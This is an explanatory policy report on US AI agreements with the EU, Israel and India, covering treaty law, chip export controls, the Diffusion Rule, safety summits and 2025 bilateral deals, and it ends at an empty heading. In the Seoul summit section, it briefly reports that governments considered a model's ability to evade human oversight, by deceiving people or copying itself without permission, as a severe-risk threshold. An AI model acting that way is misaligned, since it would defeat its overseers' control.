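# US agreements on AI with the EU, Israel and India, and the prospects for a global accord on AI controls

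## What the agreements are and what counts as an AI control

The United States has made agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) with dozens of governments, including those of Israel and India, and with the European Union (EU). As of December 2026, almost all of these texts are non-binding, so a government can ignore them without breaking international law. No global accord limits AI. The largest US-led group, Pax Silica, dates from December 2025 and coordinates governments on the AI supply chain through a non-binding declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories to the declaration by August 2026. A separate text supporting pro-growth AI policy, the AI Opportunity statement, had 35. In November, the United States and nine partners added the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Israel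 was one of the nine, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

How much such a text can help control AI depends on its legal force and on whether it sets any limits.

### From treaty to joint statement

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for the US Congress, uses the narrower American definition of a treaty as an agreement that the president has ratified after two-thirds of the Senate approved it.

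The Framework Convention on AI is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Israel but not India, and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more governments, three of them member states, must ratify the convention before it binds anyone.

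Once a treaty is in force, the rules on breaking it come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose text Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), has published. (The United States never ratified that convention, though Mulligan notes that American courts and officials generally accept it as a statement of customary law on many points.) Article 60 turns on "material breach": a state repudiates the treaty, or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If there are only two parties, the other one may then suspend the treaty or end it. With more parties the options are these:

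- All the others, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender or altogether.
- A party that the breach hits especially hard may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

A treaty that capped how powerful an AI system anyone may build would probably fall under the last of these, since one state that broke the cap could get ahead of all the others. The procedure is slow. The complaining state must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them can start conciliation. Article 60 releases the injured state only from its own obligations and provides no way to make the offender comply.

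An executive agreement binds the United States in international law as firmly as a treaty does, and a wronged partner has the same remedies. The president makes it without the Senate's consent, using authority from an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. Statutes are the most common basis in the State Department's public reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

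The weak point is that a president can easily leave. Mulligan finds it generally accepted that a president who can make an executive agreement alone can also end it alone. Senate approval adds only limited protection, because presidents now usually end treaties on their own authority too, although some members of Congress have challenged this in court. A binding text does give a partner time to prepare. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

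A memorandum of understanding can be binding or non-binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns negotiators that the title does not determine which, since the United States has signed memoranda that it considers binding. The verbs are a better clue. "Shall", "agree" and "undertake" point to a binding agreement, while "should", "intend to" and "expect to" point to a political one. "Will" is ambiguous, and the department advises against it. Binding texts also use the terms "parties" and "enters into force", where non-binding ones use "participants" and "comes into operation". If the wording leaves doubt, officials presume that the agreement is binding, so governments that want no obligation are safest including a disclaimer in the text.

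Lawyers elsewhere mostly accept such a disclaimer at face value. Oyarzábal (2026) argues in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that an express clause is enough to establish what the governments meant. He sits on the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that is drafting guidance on these texts. Fife (2026) presented the current draft definition to the commission in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations in international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a non-binding agreement can still be evidence of how governments read an older treaty.

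Joint statements and political declarations come last. Oyarzábal would not count a purely political communiqué even as a non-binding agreement, because it lacks mutual commitment. The title is again unreliable, since a "declaration" that contains definite promises is closer to a non-binding memorandum than to a communiqué.

A government that ignores a non-binding declaration faces no legal claim, and a president can drop one overnight. Ignoring one can still have political consequences. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a draft US letter warning signatories of the Pax Silica and AI Opportunity texts that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The warning would not be legally enforceable, but a government that depends on American chips has reason to take it seriously.

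Congress has little say over these texts, though it sees the more important ones. Each month, the Secretary of State must send Congress any non-binding instrument that could significantly affect US foreign policy or that the senior members of the foreign affairs committees have asked about in writing. Texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Congressional Research Service found that, for every reported instrument published up to July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers as legal authority.

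### The four kinds of control

An AI control is any government limit on AI. People who favour "AI controls" often mean quite different things, so it helps to separate four kinds.

Supply controls restrict exports of what developers need to build AI, mainly chips and the machines that make them. For instance, the US Commerce Department requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.

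Access controls restrict who may use a finished model or obtain its weights (the trained parameters that make it work). In June 2026 the US government cut off access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that the US can withdraw such models from Europe by a simple decision. Such controls work only while the developer keeps the model on servers it can close to users. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and no government can recall the copies.

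Safety rules require developers to test models, report incidents or keep safeguards in place. The EU's AI Act, the fullest example among the governments discussed here, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The only AI treaty would therefore apply to companies in Europe mainly through an existing EU law.

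Use limits ban certain uses or kinds of AI, or attach conditions to them. The AI Act also has some, such as its ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it in unrelated parts of life. The United States and other governments have a Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the non-binding instruments that the State Department has reported. A ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would also be a use limit.

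By this test the AI Opportunity statement is not a control. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched the statement, as saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". The San Francisco Declaration comes closer because it provides for five working groups to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology, but it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The legally binding controls are in domestic law, such as an American export licence or a European regulation. An international text may get several governments to adopt similar controls, but each government still has to impose them itself.

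### Who holds which part of the supply chain

What a government can restrict depends on which parts of the AI supply chain it holds. The chain runs from minerals through chipmaking machines, chips, data centres and models to applications, and no country holds all of it. Some steps are choke points, held by so few firms or countries that they can deny everyone else access.

China dominates the first step, refining most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets and electronics, and nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. Pax Silica's members want alternatives. One proposal is a 40,000-acre industrial site in the Philippines for mineral processing, chip packaging and manufacturing. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the site's partnerships with private companies still need to be finalised.

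Europe's strongest bargaining asset is its chipmaking machines. Blablová and colleagues credit the EU with the lead in photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. That lead comes from one Dutch company, ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. The Netherlands was among the new Pax Silica signatories at a Washington summit in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

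Several countries help produce AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and some of that work is done in Israel, where Nvidia and Intel have large engineering centres. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. A US restriction on AI chips therefore depends on cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea, and also from the Netherlands if the aim is to stop China from making its own chips.

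The United States has more AI data-centre capacity than any other country. Blablová and colleagues find that foreign capital finances most of Europe's new AI data centres, with American investors providing the largest share, and that nearly every AI infrastructure project there uses Nvidia hardware. Even the EU's public supercomputers, which are among the fastest in the world, run on Japanese and American systems. Who controls a foreign-financed data centre depends on the terms each member state negotiates.

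American and Chinese companies lead in AI models. The EU has few frontier models (the most capable at a given time) of its own, and European businesses rely heavily on American models and cloud services.

Applications are the most widely spread step, and the one where India has the most weight. Indian IT companies operate the computer systems of many European firms, and Blablová and colleagues note that this work increasingly involves AI. Dividing the world into two blocs would also be hard at this step, because some German carmakers develop AI for the cars they sell in China through joint ventures with Chinese companies.

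This spread of assets partly explains why the United States prefers a common declaration plus a separate deal with each partner. Bean calls this a hub-and-spoke model and sees its flexibility as a strength, because American officials can ask each partner for what it does best. He also reports criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

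### Who negotiates

The State Department leads on the US side, and Helberg has been the public face of Pax Silica. The Commerce Department issues export licences for chips, the Treasury runs sanctions and reviews some investments on security grounds, and the White House sets policy and settles disputes among the agencies. Mulligan explains that no agency may sign a binding international agreement without consulting the Secretary of State. In practice, the State Department also depends on the other agencies, because a diplomat's promise of easier access to chips has little effect until Commerce changes its licensing.

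The European Commission negotiates for the EU under a mandate from the Council, which represents the member governments. Its main forum with Washington, the Trade and Technology Council, is no longer active, and in April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets. Member states also handle some matters themselves. France, Germany and Poland are the most active in conducting their own AI diplomacy, according to Blablová and colleagues. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines, so an American negotiator who wants tighter supply controls on them has to negotiate with the Dutch.

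Israel's lead body is its National AI Directorate. In India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology handles the substance and the Ministry of External Affairs handles the diplomacy.

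## Shared safety commitments and chip rules, 2023 to January 2025

Under President Joe Biden, the United States sought wide agreement among countries, including China, that the most capable AI models could be dangerous. It also restricted who could buy the chips needed to build them. The Commerce Department first limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits in October 2023, about two weeks before American and Chinese officials attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

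### The summits at Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and Israel. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

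The governments promised very little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, which they accepted might differ by country. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. No clause limits what anyone may build or provides for verification, and the only item with a date is a plan to meet again in 2024.

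A smaller group discussed model testing on the summit's second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government 2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies. The group did not include China, India or Israel.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the main text at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government 2024). It includes an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and study their risks. A day later, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India and Israel, endorsed a more specific second statement. They planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for a summit in France. Candidates included the ability to help a terrorist group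 make a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not sign. The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds.

Companies made the firmest promises at Seoul. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments 2024), 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set out the thresholds above which the company considered risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. If it could not, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

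Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR 2025), a report by an American organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR web page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no policy. Three are Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), and the others are France's Mistral, America's Inflection AI and an institute in the United Arab Emirates. Chinese developers therefore did sign the Seoul commitments, but these three had not published the policy they promised.

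The safety institutes formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada 2024) lists ten founding members, including the United States and the European Commission but not China, India or Israel. Members agreed to work together on the science of testing but took on no legal duties, and developers don't need the network's approval to release a model. The network still exists with a narrower purpose, and in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex (2025) reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members have since met in Seoul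 and issued a guide to good practice, which Britain's AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### Other forums: Brussels, Strasbourg and New York

The United States and the EU created the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 as a series of ministerial meetings with working groups. Its main product on AI was a December 2022 roadmap for comparing ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. A shared list of technical definitions followed. Neither required the EU to change the AI Act, which it was then negotiating, or the United States to pass an AI law. Ministers last met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the forum lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

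The only treaty from this period is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Once it has enough ratifications to enter into force, each party must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also require risk assessments, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. Each party has wide discretion over all other companies, because it may either apply the convention's rules to them or address the risks by other means. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

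In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-sponsored resolution that urged governments to put safeguards on civilian AI and help poorer countries benefit from the technology. China sponsored a second resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which also passed by consensus in July, with American support. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which was almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls. Neither resolution is binding. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it.

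### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

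The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side of the meeting, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese side, and the technical ministries supported it. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady relations, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate.

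The United States and China issued separate accounts of the talks and no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the chip controls. China also wanted the UN at the centre of AI rule-making, which the United States did not endorse. Singer considers the talks a failure and says that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which it would have eased export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Geopolitechs, however, counts a calm discussion as progress in itself, given how tense relations were.

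One agreement followed in November 2024, when Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this result. That is plausible, though six months and much other diplomacy came between the talks and the agreement.

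The statement was the first limit on AI use that both countries' leaders had endorsed. The limit is narrow, since each military can still use AI to detect an attack or draft options for a commander. It also has no verification. According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would rather the two governments agree on detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia. The US and China held no further formal talks on AI risk for the rest of Biden's term, and agreed to resume them only in May 2026.

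### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to the whole world. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS 2025), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the security case. Officials feared that advanced models would help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House 2025) adds a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

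The rule began by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. How easily a buyer could get one, or avoid needing one, depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore counted as Chinese. The regulatory text (BIS 2025) sorts countries into what commentators soon called three tiers:

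- Tier one was the United States and 18 partners, whose own companies could buy without limit. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan.
- Tier two was most of the world, about 150 countries, including Israel, India and the other 17 EU members. These countries faced caps.
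- Tier three was China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Officials would normally refuse a licence.

The caps used a unit called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The basic cap for a tier-two country was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

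A buyer in a tier-two country had several ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025–2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave assurances to Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| "National verified end user", per company per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

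Ordinary licences counted towards a country's cap but small orders did not, and the White House expected small orders to cover the great majority of purchases. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), by India's Takshashila Institution, says licences were counted on a first-come, first-served basis. Once a country reached its cap, officials would refuse further applications. A government could double the cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

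Verified end users were companies that BIS had vetted in advance. Each had its own allowance, separate from the country's (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS 2025). In return, the company had to meet strict security standards, remove Chinese chips from its supply chain, report all its advanced chips twice a year and open its records to American officials. It also had to show that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for instance by timing how long signals took to reach nearby servers. None of the safety declarations included verification this extensive.

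Big American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single approval. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside tier-one countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one tier-two country.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Officials would normally refuse a licence to a company from outside tier one. Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, which meant the threshold would rise as open models improved.

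### Why partners objected

Joining the safety effort was not enough to put a country in tier one. Singapore had signed the Seoul Declaration and helped found the network of safety institutes, yet it was in tier two. The White House described the exempt countries as having strong technology protection and interests aligned with America's. *Computational Resource Control*, by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, called the method behind the country allocations ambiguous.

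The EU objected that the caps divided its members. According to *US export controls of AI chips* (European Parliament 2025), they covered all eleven formerly communist countries that have joined since 2004, as well as Austria, Luxembourg, Portugal, Greece, Malta and Cyprus. The rule therefore split a single market in which goods move freely. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of "artificial divisions". Two members of the European Commission argued in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

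The practical damage was less certain. *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science Business 2025) reports fears that the rule would disrupt plans to train models on European supercomputers. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish institute PISM expected no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, but said the rule could later harm the country's ability to develop advanced models.

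Israel faced a cap on chips that its own engineers had helped to design. Most Israeli buyers would have stayed under the 1,700-chip allowance, as the business newspaper Globes noted in *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. The bigger worry was that the 7 per cent limit would lead American cloud companies to build their data centres elsewhere. An official told parliament that the defence ministry was speeding up purchases before the rule took effect.

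Globes attributes Israel's place in tier two to its lack of a law against technology leaking to China. Washington had wanted such a law since 2021, and an earlier Israeli government had begun talks on the subject but fell before finishing them. In *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, also from Globes, the economy ministry said it was working on legislation to meet American standards. The rule had therefore begun to push Israel towards tighter controls of its own four months before exporters had to comply.

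India objected mainly to the size of the cap, which was the same for its 1.4 billion people as for Malta's half a million. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report on a meeting of American and Indian officials, companies and experts in April 2025. An executive from an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed the cap, since about 17,000 next-generation chips would use it up. Participants still agreed that Washington had good reason to stop smuggling and to keep the training of advanced models out of hostile countries. They wanted caps that took account of a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States.

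*The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a strategic objection to the rule, arguing that capped countries would slowly reduce their dependence on American technology rather than rebel openly. The rule exempted open-weight models, which gave capped countries a reason to favour them, and Chinese companies were offering good ones. Nvidia and Oracle also attacked the rule, though both had sales at stake.

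The caps never took full effect. In May 2025, days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

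## The United States turns to bilateral deals, February to November 2025

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule was part of a wider change of policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and was the closest thing the United States had to a federal safety rule for frontier models. Over the next ten months, the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI and made separate deals with friendly governments, mostly about selling them American technology.

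### The refusal in Paris

France and India hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The version of the closing statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed the statement, but the United States, Britain and Israel did not.

Signing would have required very little of Washington. The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, and they reaffirmed the UN's plans for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. On dangerous models, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The text contained no AI controls, so the American objection was to its general direction.

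Vice President JD Vance explained that objection at the summit, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He offered to work with every country present if international rules helped developers build AI, but warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

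A British government spokesman said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Unlike the United States, which wanted less regulation, Britain apparently wanted a more substantial text.

### Why Washington withdrew the chip caps

The Commerce Department said it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May because the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The second reason closely matches what the EU, Israel and India had been saying. The department promised to issue a replacement rule later.

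The United States kept its controls aimed at China. On the same day, the department warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, and about the possible consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. Older licensing rules also stayed in force, covering the Gulf states but not the EU, India or Israel. The US government could therefore still legally control chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though it no longer had that power over sales to the EU or India.

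### The Action Plan and the export programme

The administration set out its full strategy on 23 July in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The international part of the plan argues that if American companies do not meet other countries' demand for AI, Chinese companies will. It therefore calls for the United States to sell its chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes this as a move from restricting exports to promoting them.

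An executive order of the same date created the sales programme. Under the order, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the Commerce Department had 90 days to set up a scheme in which groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
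- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- measures to keep the models secure
- applications for specific uses, such as health care or farming

The companies must say who will build, own and operate the data centres, and must comply with American export controls. Officials can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. A package is convenient for a government with little AI industry of its own, but it leaves that government dependent on American suppliers for everything from chips to applications.

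The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that these exports come with conditions. The Action Plan recommends looking into location checks on advanced chips, to confirm that they are not in "countries of concern", and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines as well as on whole machines. Under the plan, allies should copy American controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American firms may not. If they do, Washington should use secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The plan also favours plurilateral controls, agreed among chosen partners, over relying only on multilateral treaty bodies.

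The plan is much weaker on safety. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, work with developers to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It does not recommend requiring developers to submit their models.

### The rejection of global governance at the UN

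Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took this position to the UN Security Council on 24 September. He said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and, in the same sentence, rejected "global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

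He had another reason besides his dislike of bureaucracy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that he called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future, an "ideological fixation". A government that holds this view has little reason to accept shared limits. He offered help building "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. This is an unusual use of "sovereign", since the supplier could later restrict the infrastructure.

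The speech divided commentators. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed it as a respectful but firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. Axios (2025) warned that if AI causes disasters, the United States may be outside any agreement on dealing with them. Both reactions overstate the UN's plans. The new panel was to write scientific reports and the dialogue was to let governments talk, and neither had any power to regulate. The administration was also still open to some international work on AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

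### India and the TRUST initiative

The first of the bilateral deals came two days after the Paris summit, when Trump received India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, at the White House. Their *India - U.S. Joint Statement*, on Modi's website narendramodi.in (2025), launched an initiative called TRUST, short for "Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology". Its clauses on AI are as follows:

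- By the end of 2025, the two governments would work with companies on a roadmap for large American-built AI infrastructure in India, identifying what stood in the way of financing, building, powering and connecting it.
- They would cooperate on data centres, access to AI processors, and new models and applications.
- While doing so, they would address the "protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies", and also reduce regulatory barriers.
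- They would encourage the use of "verified technology vendors".
- They would redouble efforts to "address export controls" and make technology transfer easier, again with attention to security.

The controls here are supply controls, which the leaders did not define. India did not name a law it would pass or a Chinese supplier it would exclude, and the AI clauses contain no safety rule. The phrase "address export controls" could even mean loosening them, which India wanted because it was then in the Diffusion Rule's capped tier. Three months later Washington dropped the caps for everyone, so India got what it most wanted without giving up anything specific. Relations then worsened. In August, Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil, and the first part of a trade agreement, planned for that autumn, was delayed until 2026.

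### The August statement with the EU

The US-EU joint statement of 21 August is mainly a tariff deal. The United States set a ceiling of 15 per cent on its tariffs for most European goods, and the EU said it intended to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Three of the 19 points in European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) matter for AI:

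- Point 5 covers chips. The EU "intends" to buy American AI chips worth $40 billion or more for its computing centres. It also plans to bring its security rules for technology "in line with those of the United States" and keep them there, so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". Once the requirements are in place, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports".
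- Point 17 covers digital trade. Both sides commit to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirms that it will not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic.
- Point 19 covers economic security, and includes cooperation on export controls and on screening investments.

The German Marshall Fund (2025) confirms that the framework is not legally binding, as verbs like "intends" and "plans" suggest. The $40 billion is best read as a forecast, because the Commission buys few chips and the total depends on European companies and member governments. The figure is also well above the €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" (very large public-private data centres) that the Commission announced in February.

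The security clause is a potentially important supply control. An EU official called it a key term of the deal, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). The South China Morning Post reads "destinations of concern" as a euphemism for China and concludes that Washington still expects to control where the chips end up. The EU's gain is less obvious, because most European buyers already needed no American licence. The EU may have wanted protection from the promised replacement rule, and it was negotiating under the threat of much higher tariffs on all its exports.

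### Britain, Japan and South Korea

The United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain in September and others with Japan and South Korea in late October. All three are statements of intent. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain calls the two governments "Participants", the usual term in a non-binding text. McKenzie (2025) reports in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that the two Asian deals are also non-binding.

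The British deal has the most to do with safety. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute are to share good practice in measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). This could help both governments notice a dangerous model, but nobody has to submit a model for testing or act on a bad result. The United States suspended work on the deal in December 2025 because of trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on large digital companies.

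The South Korean deal does contain a supply control. *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea* quotes the White House saying it would strengthen "both countries' export controls and enforcement". This matters because South Korean firms make most of the memory that AI chips need. The deal also redirects work between CAISI and the Korean AI Safety Institute towards measurement and standards, and the two governments plan to ease rules on where companies must store data.

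The deal with Japan focuses on "pro-innovation" AI policy and on exporting American and Japanese technology together. BowerGroupAsia's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* describes export promotion as the main US aim in the Japanese and South Korean deals, and says they align the two countries' industrial spending more closely with US goals on China.

### The chip agreements with the Gulf states

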